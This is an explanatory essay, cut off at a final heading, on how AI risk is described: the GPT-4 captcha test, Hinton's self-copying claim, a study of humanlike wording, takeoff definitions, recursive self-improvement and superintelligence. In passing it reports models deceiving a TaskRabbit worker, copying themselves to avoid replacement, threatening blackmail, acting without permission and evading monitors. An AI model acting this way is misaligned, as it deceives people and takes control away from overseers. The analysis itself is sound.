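The public knows the idea of a scheming AI largely from stories about single tests. One of the best known is about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a captcha, a kind of picture puzzle that websites use to block bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on American television in 2024 and repeated it in the New York Times. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared his version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test.

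| Part of the story | Harari's version | Quanta Magazine's account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a helper | GPT-4 went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, when it could not solve the captcha | Researchers instructed it to hire someone and told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account |
| Identity and money | Not mentioned | Researchers gave it a false name, Mary Brown, and a credit card |
| Contact with the worker | GPT-4 asked for help | People dealt with the worker on its behalf |
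| Losing the thread | Not mentioned | People reminded it that the worker could solve captchas |
| The worker asks if it is a robot | It said that it had a vision impairment | The same |

Harari concluded that AI is already able to "manipulate people". His account doesn't mention the prompts and help GPT-4 received, so listeners would naturally suppose that it had thought of hiring a person by itself. Harari may not have removed those details himself, because OpenAI's published safety document on GPT-4 also leaves them out.

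Still, GPT-4 produced a false excuse that helped complete the task, and Quanta Magazine's account doesn't suggest that the researchers supplied it. The article explains the excuse as statistically likely text, since many people online describe the trouble captchas cause visually impaired people. That is plausible, but a statistically likely falsehood can still mislead a worker. The missing details weaken the claim that GPT-4 devised a scheme much more than they weaken the claim that a model can deceive someone during a task.

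On 14 April, Quanta Magazine corrected its description of how people had guided the model in the story. The corrected article attributes the test to the Alignment Research Center but, a paragraph later, says OpenAI's researchers gave the instructions. The article argues against treating chatbots as minds, yet it describes the AI as forgetting what it was doing.

The article makes a similar case against Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In response, Quanta Magazine cites Apollo Research transcripts in which testers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it an email that said it would be replaced and explained how to copy itself. But Hinton told the magazine he had relied on a passage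 in an Anthropic document, so he and the magazine may have been referring to different tests.

Hinton also defended his wording by saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that people don't behave like this. Someone sent for coffee, for example, doesn't begin by accumulating the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo sets a higher standard for wanting. He thinks a system can care about its survival only if it must constantly maintain itself, as a living cell does. Survival would then be its central concern rather than a means to another goal.

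Quanta Magazine's writer concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI developing a will to live and turning on people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. Two tests in which people supplied the goal are not enough evidence for that conclusion. Mitchell herself warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing", and the account holder would be harmed whether or not the system met Di Paolo's standard.

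A short version of the TaskRabbit story can be accurate: "Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person online and helped it do so. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 gave a false excuse."

### The claim that humanlike words mislead

Harari's listeners lacked important facts, but critics also complain that words such as "decided" and "thinks" mislead even people who have all the facts. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look vaguer than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that humanlike wording oversells AI systems, encourages misplaced trust and hides the people who build and use them. Some educators apply the same concern to teaching. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*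 (2026) cites Ruiz and Glazer, who advise against calling an AI system a "genius" or its errors "hallucinations" in front of students.

These are partly testable predictions about readers. *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 815 people in the United States who had English as their main language and no background in computer science. Each person received one of five reading packets at random. Two packets described large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. For each pair, one packet described the technology in humanlike terms and the other in plainer terms. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained articles on the dangers of AI.

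Each of the four ordinary packets was seven or eight pages long and drew on three published articles. Hou and colleagues rewrote the packets to replace verbs strongly associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and to describe the AI as a tool that people use rather than as an actor.

| Subject | Humanlike wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| How language models work | "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |
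| A sudden improvement in training | "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | "consistently low before all of a sudden improving" |
| Recommendation systems | "smart engines" | "complex sets of algorithms" |

It is hard to change the wording without changing the content. One humanlike article mentions work to stop a hypothetical superintelligence from "going rogue", while the plainer version mentions "predictable and reliable outcomes" from very advanced models. In the humanlike packet, the model uses deep learning to understand how words and sentences fit together, while in the plainer one, developers gain that understanding. Slips like these would probably exaggerate the effect of the wording, so they matter less if the study finds little effect.

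Participants answered questions before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues compared the changes. They measured 13 outcomes:

- how much responsibility for harm participants assigned to the user, to the developer or deployer, and to the AI itself (three outcomes);
- whether humans might lose control of AI;
- whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether participants would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace experts or human company (six outcomes, plus an average of the six);
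- how far testing can make AI safe;
- whether AI is good or bad for society.

Everyone also took a short reading test after each article. Hou and colleagues started with 900 responses and excluded people who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. They used the tests to screen participants, not to measure whether either wording was easier to understand. Of the 200 people who began each language-model packet, 175 remained in the humanlike group and 162 in the plainer group. The plainer text might have been harder, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers also removed people with computing backgrounds.

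### What a Bayes factor measures

A conventional significance test cannot show that wording has no effect. It asks how surprising the results would be if there were none, and an unsurprising result could simply mean that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

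A value of 8 means that the data were eight times as probable under "no effect" as under an effect. The reverse ratio, BF₁₀, measures support for an effect. Hou and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as weak or inconclusive evidence, values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

The Bayes factor measures how far people should change their minds, but their final belief also depends on their initial one. Someone who thought "effect" and "no effect" equally likely, and then saw a BF₀₁ of 8, should put the chance of no effect at 8/9, or about 89%. Someone who initially thought an effect three times as likely as no effect should put the chance of no effect at 8/(8 + 3), or about 73%.

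"There is an effect" predicts nothing until someone says how large the effect might be. Hou and colleagues assumed that it would follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation, τ, equal to one-eighth of the width of the answer scale. On a five-point scale, which is four points wide, τ is 0.5. If *d* is the observed difference between the groups and *s* is its standard error (a measure of how much chance alone would move it), the factor is approximately:

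BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(d²/2s²) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

If the observed difference is 0.03 points, the standard error is 0.05 and τ is 0.5, the formula gives about 8.4 in favour of no effect. A difference of 0.2 points would give about 270 in favour of an effect. The answer also depends on τ. If the researchers had expected effects only half as large, the 0.03-point difference would give about 4.3 in favour of no effect, because a hypothesis of small effects makes nearly the same predictions as a hypothesis of none.

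### What the five packets changed

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence that humanlike wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes (Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2). The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive (1.8). Three of the outcomes concerned responsibility, which bears directly on Brookings' concern. All three favoured no effect (6.4 to 7.3), so people who read about systems that think and decide did not noticeably shift blame from companies to machines.

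The Doomsday packet did change some opinions. Its 97 readers became 0.40 points less positive about AI's effect on society on the five-point scale (Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change). Readers of the ordinary packets became slightly more positive, by 0.13 points after either version of the language-model text, 0.10 points after the humanlike text on recommendation systems, and 0.05 points after the plainer one. Doomsday readers also lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37 for a change). The evidence favoured no change in their answers on user responsibility and developer responsibility, or in their average answer to the six replacement questions, and was inconclusive for the other eight outcomes.

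The result for loss of control, one of those eight, may understate the packet's effect. The questions participants answered after reading contained bolder claims than the ones they answered before, for example that humans may no longer be able to switch off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 among readers of the ordinary packets, so the Doomsday packet may have raised concern about control relative to the other texts. Hou and colleagues compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, which cannot show this difference. Their question about society was identical both times, so that result doesn't have this problem.

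The evidence that wording has no effect is also weaker than the combined results suggest. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology separately, using smaller and larger values of τ, and found the results "generally consistent". No outcome switched to favouring an effect. But when they halved τ, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The study is evidence against large immediate effects but does not rule out small ones, which Hou and colleagues note could matter if millions of people read such language for years.

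In a writing task, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and an AI model, GPT-5.4, counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions. In a check of 100 samples, a person had also identified 94% of the phrases the model flagged. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that Doomsday readers used more of these phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is weak on their own scale, so either the number or the word "strong" is wrong. Participants also saw a different picture the second time, which might account for some of any increase.

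Hou and colleagues didn't reword the Doomsday packet, which included Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Nobody read about the same dangers in plainer language, so the experiment doesn't show whether "Claude threatened to reveal the affair" alarms people more than "Claude output a message threatening to reveal the affair". That comparison would be the most useful one for writers on AI risk. The packets that were reworded dealt mostly with thinking, learning and deciding, so they also provide little evidence about "want".

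### An earlier test with invented products

The closest earlier experiment measured trust in products. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and described each product in both humanlike and plainer terms. Their 954 participants saw one product from each pair described in humanlike terms and the other in plainer terms. They then chose which they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better results, or both.

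Overall, the wording made almost no difference. Participants chose the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions about personal trust, or 51%, which is within the range expected by chance. But they leaned toward humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants and, in the first of two rounds, toward plainer descriptions of drones.

Inie and colleagues sorted humanlike wording into four types: words for thinking, words for acting independently, biological metaphors such as "neurons", and words for communicating. They described the recommendation systems and assistants with thinking words in the first round and with words for independent action in the second. People showed a similar preference for the humanlike versions both times, so the kind of product probably mattered more than the type of wording. Age was the only personal characteristic associated with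 a preference, and only people aged 61 to 65 showed a strong one, which could easily be chance given so many subgroups.

Participants had to choose one product from each pair, and some wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the less bad one. The experiment could therefore measure which description people preferred, but not whether humanlike wording changes their trust in AI generally. Together with Hou and colleagues' results, its findings suggest that such wording is unlikely to have a large immediate effect on readers. Neither study tested repeated exposure or conversations with a chatbot that refers to itself as "I".

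### Proposals for replacement terms

Three of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender, published a fuller case for changing the vocabulary in February 2026, in the journal First Monday. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, summarises their eight categories of humanlike language, which range from thinking and emotion to job titles such as "tutor". Their replacements include:

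| Common wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| chatbots are good at… | chatbots are good for… |
| answer | output |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

In Glessmer's summary, the advice for words that attribute emotion to a machine is not to use them. In June 2026, Bender and Inie followed with a practical guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

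The experiments don't refute this proposal, because it rests partly on accuracy. Glessmer reports that Inie, Zukerman and Bender argue that better terms make a paper's claims "more realistic and clearer", which could be true even if readers' opinions stay the same. Avoiding "want" also guards against glosslighting better than redefining it does, since a writer who never uses the word can't exploit its familiar meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares do at least state their special meaning openly.

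Some of the replacements work better than others. "The students used ChatGPT" is shorter and clearer than the original. "Probabilistic automation" would puzzle most newspaper readers, and Bender and Inie admit that technical descriptions often mean little to the average user. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out the developers, although one aim of the proposal is to make people's role in AI visible. "Developers use data to set the model's weights" would include them.

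Attributing the action to people also fails when a system does something that nobody asked for. When GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without permission, it would have been false to write that people had used it to exceed their instructions. OpenAI was responsible for the model, but readers also need to know that the behaviour was unplanned. A writer can avoid the verb "wants" and describe the behaviour that the behavioural definition refers to, for example by reporting that the system tried three other routes after an engineer blocked the first, and saying who set the task.

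## Takeoff: one word for several claims about speed

"Takeoff" is harder than "wants" to replace with a description of behaviour, because nobody has yet observed the change from human-level to far superhuman AI that it refers to. People who predict a "fast" or "slow" takeoff may be making any of four claims:

- **Duration**: how long AI takes to get from human level to far superhuman.
- **Sudden jump**: whether one system is much more capable than the systems just before it.
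- **Self-acceleration**: whether AI speeds up the development of better AI.
- **Economic growth**: how quickly world output rises as a result.

One claim can be true while another is false. AI ability could rise in small steps that follow each other within weeks, which would be a short takeoff without a sudden jump. AI could also speed up AI research inside a few laboratories while the economy barely changes. None of the four claims includes a start date. Someone might expect AI to reach human level in 2060 and far exceed it within a day, or expect human-level AI next year followed by decades of gradual improvement.

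### Tests based on time and on the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, adds that the duration affects which responses are feasible. Governments could negotiate a treaty and train inspectors during a takeoff that lasted decades, but in one that lasted days they could only carry out plans they already had.

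Other writers use the same words with different limits. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and five years are therefore both moderate by Bostrom's definition, but by theirs the first is fast and the second is slow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* starts measuring before AI reaches human level. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

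The length of a takeoff is hard to measure when people don't agree on when it starts or ends. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms and prefers to look for effects in the outside world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, had already proposed an economic test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

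Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year on average, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes growth at about six times that 3% rate, followed by even faster growth.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the technology itself. He argues that somebody should build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the world. There is some historical support for this view. AI Impacts found only two apparent cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling within a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records from such early dates are sparse,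 and past economies may be a poor guide to one in which machines do the research.

### One scenario with opposite labels

In this invented scenario, AI becomes useful well before it reaches human level, and then improves enormously in one week.

| Date | What happens | World output (January 2028 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | AI does a small share of paid mental work | 100 |
| January 2029 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 112 |
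| January 2030 | Businesses adopt it widely | 130 |
| January 2031 | Adoption continues | 158 |
| January 2032 | AI is still short of human level at some tasks | 202 |
| 3 March 2032 | AI reaches human level at all cognitive tasks | – |
| 10 March 2032 | AI far exceeds humans at nearly all of them | – |
| January 2033 | Companies are still building the factories it designed | 300 |
| January 2034 | The factories are running | 700 |

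If world output doubles between January 2028 and January 2032, and the first one-year doubling starts later in 2032, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but fast by Bostrom's categories.

| Test | Relevant part of the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 7 days from human level to far superhuman | Fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | The same 7 days | Fast |
| Compute-centric measure | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About 3 years and 2 months |
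| Christiano | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Slow |

A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's categories but fail Christiano's test for a slow one. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and becomes far superhuman in 2050, but governments keep it out of most industries. World output grows by 3% a year until 2050, when governments lift the restrictions, and then doubles in a year. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's categories because AI took 20 years to go from human level to far superhuman. It fails Christiano's test because output didn't first double over four years.

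Even within the economic test, futures that would seem nearly the same to people living through them can get different labels. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* treats world output as the sum of human output and AI output, with AI output tripling every year. Suppose human output stays at 100. When AI output reaches 100, the total is 200. A year later it is 100 + 300 = 400, the first doubling within a year. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was 100/3⁴, or about 1.2, and the total was 101.2. The total therefore grew by 98% over those four years, just short of the doubling that would make the takeoff slow. If AI output grew 2.9-fold each year instead of tripling, the four-year doubling would come first and the takeoff would be slow.

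Specialists have also complained about the labels. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), forum contributor Raemon recalls long assuming that a slow takeoff takes longer. Many specialists use "slow" to mean smooth progress without a sudden jump. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would finish sooner on average, because people would use each improvement in AI to work on the next one. Policymakers who hear "slow" may wrongly conclude that they have plenty of time. Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which describe whether there is a sudden jump but not how long the takeoff lasts.

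As Cotra describes it, even a "slow" takeoff should give little comfort. On a typical fast view, once AI fully automates AI research, it becomes unfathomably superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On a typical slow view, AI must also automate physical work such as making chips, so the world takes a few years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI catastrophe instead expect automating scientific research with AI to speed it up modestly, or just to maintain its previous pace, so even a slow takeoff would seem astonishingly fast to them.

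### The argument over what one book assumes

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, led to a dispute over which of these claims its argument depends on. In *More Was Possible*, a review published in Asterisk magazine in September 2025, Clara Collier argued that it depends on a fast takeoff, which the book never defends. Collier defined a fast takeoff as rapid and sharp progress from below to above human ability on most or all intellectual tasks, which combines a short duration with a sudden jump. She found only two sentences on the idea in the book's introduction.

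Collier thought the argument depended on fast takeoff because Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them, so in her view they would have more than one try.

A MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's. The reply quotes an earlier version of the review, in which Collier called the undefended idea an "intelligence explosion" and said that everything else in the book rested on it. An intelligence explosion, which specialists also call FOOM, is a claim about self-acceleration, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. Collier's current text says "fast takeoff" instead, and mentions that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version, denied that his arguments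 depend on fast takeoff.

The MIRI researcher agreed that Yudkowsky considers an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, but denied that the book's argument depends on one. In the book's story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until it had already won. The researcher also separated several ideas that Collier had combined. Progress can be continuous and still very fast, and an intelligence explosion need not produce a single dominant AI, because several could become superhuman at about the same time.

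The researcher compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth to explain how many tries people would get. Engineers know a good deal about spacecraft, which would help them deflect the asteroid, but they would get only one try because failure would kill everyone. Practice on weaker AIs could likewise teach people something, but it would not be practice on a system capable of taking over the world.

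Collier replied in the comments that several drafts had tried to distinguish FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and that she then "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She kept the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Such a sudden jump doesn't require AI to redesign itself.

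Collier objected to the book's certainty. She accepted that building superintelligence would carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she thought gradual progress gave people a fair chance of survival and Yudkowsky and Soares had not ruled this out. She expected a wide range of systems that would outperform human experts but could not take over the world alone, partly because tasks such as developing a biological weapon need slow physical experiments. She thought people's response to those systems could change the outcome.

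The asteroid comparison shows that there can be only one try even without a sudden jump. But it doesn't show how useful earlier practice would be, which depends on how closely weaker systems resemble the first dangerous one. The MIRI researcher said that resemblance is hard to predict. If so, the book's argument can support serious alarm without a jump, but it can't easily support certainty. One of the book's defenders in the comments agreed that the book doesn't prove superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

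### Whether a lay reader could tell

Collier and her critics also disagreed about what happens in the Sable story. Collier read it as being about an AI that "wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. Sable's makers set it to think for sixteen hours, and the narration continues: "A new sort of mind begins to think." A critic pointed to another passage: "Are Sable's new thoughts unprecedented? Not really." Yudkowsky and Soares then explain that AI models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024.

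The critic also corrected Collier on a technical detail. She had written that Sable develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in numbers that people cannot read directly, but in the story engineers had already built Sable to reason that way. Another participant thought her point still held once corrected, because the story still contains a sudden jump. During the night, Sable's thoughts turn into something like a different language, which makes it more capable and defeats the tools that monitor it. The critic replied that such changes are normal when companies train a new model, and that Sable had only become clever enough for an old kind of plan to succeed.

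All of these people knew the background and could quote the text, yet they could not agree whether the story contains a jump. A lay reader would probably notice that Sable changes overnight and wins within months, but would find it much harder to work out that Yudkowsky and Soares regard the overnight change as optional. MIRI's online resources discuss gradual progress and the possibility of several competing AIs, but many readers of the book will never read them.

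Nobody in the exchange tested lay readers. A researcher could ask them whether the book's conclusion would still hold if AI improved gradually over ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer yes, so a reader who answered no would have missed part of their argument, whether or not the argument is right. Two sentences in the introduction might prevent the mistake: "AI does not have to improve suddenly for this to happen. The danger is that nobody can safely practise on a system that could take over the world." A reader could then see that Collier disputes whether practice on weaker systems would be enough.

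### Recursive self-improvement

News reports about AI companies now usually call self-acceleration "recursive self-improvement". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and start an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio credits Yudkowsky with popularising the newer phrase and notes that people now connect it with AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision.

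"Recursive" means the result of each round feeds into the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each model lets it develop the next in 80% of the time the last one took. The next three models would take about 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. Even an endless series of models would take only 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. Real development would run into some other limit before then, such as a shortage of chips, but the example shows why people speak of an explosion.

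Now suppose that each new model is also 25% harder to develop than the last. The two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the company releases a model every 12 months indefinitely. Bostrom expressed this balance in an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate of improvement. AI help raises optimization power, but whether progress accelerates also depends on how recalcitrance changes.

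Popular definitions mostly leave out this balance. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) defines the term as techniques that let AI systems contribute to improving later versions of themselves. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both definitions are easy to understand, but they are broader than Good's, in which the machine itself is the designer. They would cover an assistant that finds a few bugs and has no lasting effect on the pace of research.

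Experts disagree about how much AI's help with AI research matters. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

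### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave the public two different impressions within about six weeks. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

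In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

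These accounts are partly compatible. AI help might let a company release several versions of a model more quickly without changing how fast its best model improves. It might also keep progress steady as research gets harder, as in the example where the two effects cancel. And the company may have changed its assessment as the later models came out. But the accounts emphasise different causes for the recent gains, and someone who read only the November headlines would not learn that the company had measured no significant acceleration in October.

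Figures on who writes the code show that AI takes part in its own development, which self-acceleration requires, but not that development has become faster. The News International, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The capability index bears more directly on self-acceleration, and Argon's above-trend score is relevant to whether there was a sudden jump.

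### Anthropic's 26%

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

Salvaggio reports that Anthropic claimed in May that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software. That figure and the 26% figure from August measure different things, since Claude can write most of the code for a project that a person plans and directs. Someone who treated them as the same measure could conclude that Claude's role had shrunk.

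The 26% figure bears on self-acceleration only as a measure of how much research Claude directs. It does not show how much faster research became. Suppose that the work Claude led used to take up 26% of a project's time, that Claude now finishes it instantly and that everything else takes as long as before. The project would take 74% of its former time, which makes it 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as the people it replaced, the speed would not change. If it also helped people with the remaining 74%, the gain could be larger than 35%. The figure also has no direct bearing on how long a takeoff would last or on economic growth.

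An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to measuring acceleration. According to Salvaggio, METR concluded in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". If the causes simply add up, that help accounts for 0.8 of the extra year, and without it Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' progress instead of 2. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

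Even if METR is right, one doubling of the pace is different from a pace that keeps rising. Anthropic appears to reserve "recursive self-improvement" for something that has not yet happened. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* quotes the company's page as saying that it "is not inevitable" but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for something that had already helped Google DeepMind release four models. A reader who compared the two companies' statements could easily think that Google DeepMind had reached a stage that Anthropic had not, when the companies may only be using different definitions.

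## Superintelligence: a research term that became an official name for all AI

By most definitions, a takeoff ends in superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than people. In September 2026, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for all AI, and the legal definition behind it is broad enough to include a spam filter. Readers now have to work out which meaning a writer intends.

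### The research meaning

Bostrom made the term widely known with *Superintelligence*, using it for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every field that matters. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". In an interview for Newsweek, the entrepreneur Guy Zidkia compares it with "the best human minds" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

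These definitions are similar but set different standards. Military capacity belongs to states more than to individuals, so MIRI seems to be comparing AI with human organisations as well as the cleverest people. An AI that could outthink every general but had no weapons or factories might meet Zidkia's definition but not MIRI's. Someone can therefore expect AI to surpass the best human minds soon and still doubt that it could overpower a country.

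Explainers usually separate superintelligence from artificial general intelligence by level of ability. A general system can handle the range of tasks that people handle, and a superintelligent one does so far better than they can. A system that excels at only one task is neither. AlphaGo Zero, for example, went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human, but it could do nothing else. Zidkia blurs this distinction by describing superintelligence as surpassing people "across multiple disciplines rather than within a single specialized field", which could describe a system that beats people at law and chemistry but is hopeless at everything else.

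MIRI doubts that AI will stay at human level for long, partly for physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. MIRI expects weak systems to be above human level at some skills and below it at others, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. If that is right, the line between general AI and superintelligence will matter little in practice, but an explainer still needs both terms to describe the dispute over takeoff.

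### The case for "normal technology"

Some critics would rather not organise the discussion around superintelligence. The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It calls superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and objects that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as something like a separate species.

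"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It offers the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It argues that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on separating three processes that people tend to merge when they talk about superintelligence: researchers inventing new methods, companies turning them into products, and people and organisations deciding whether to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social transformation to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's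 jobs as it advances.

MIRI's timetable and this one could both be right, because MIRI's is about capability and this one is about adoption. MIRI said it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. AI could reach that level in 2035 while most businesses took until 2060 to reorganise around it. The two views conflict over whether slow adoption protects anyone. It would if AI could affect the world only through the people who choose to use it. But the system MIRI fears would act on its own aims, so it could affect the world without being widely adopted.

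Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that policies inspired by the concept can do harm. If AI turns out to be normal, they write, drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things "much worse", and the damage will resemble that of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. As a hypothetical example, a rule that allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced models would protect those companies' profits whether or not it made anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

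The "if" matters because they present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be normal and a 20% chance that a superintelligence will escape control agrees with them about the median, but may still want drastic measures because of the 20%. They could answer that those measures would do damage if AI turns out to be normal, but weighing that damage against the risk requires the probabilities they decline to give. They describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they do not claim that progress will stop at the world they describe. They suggest that planning for what follows would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

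### From a speech to an executive order

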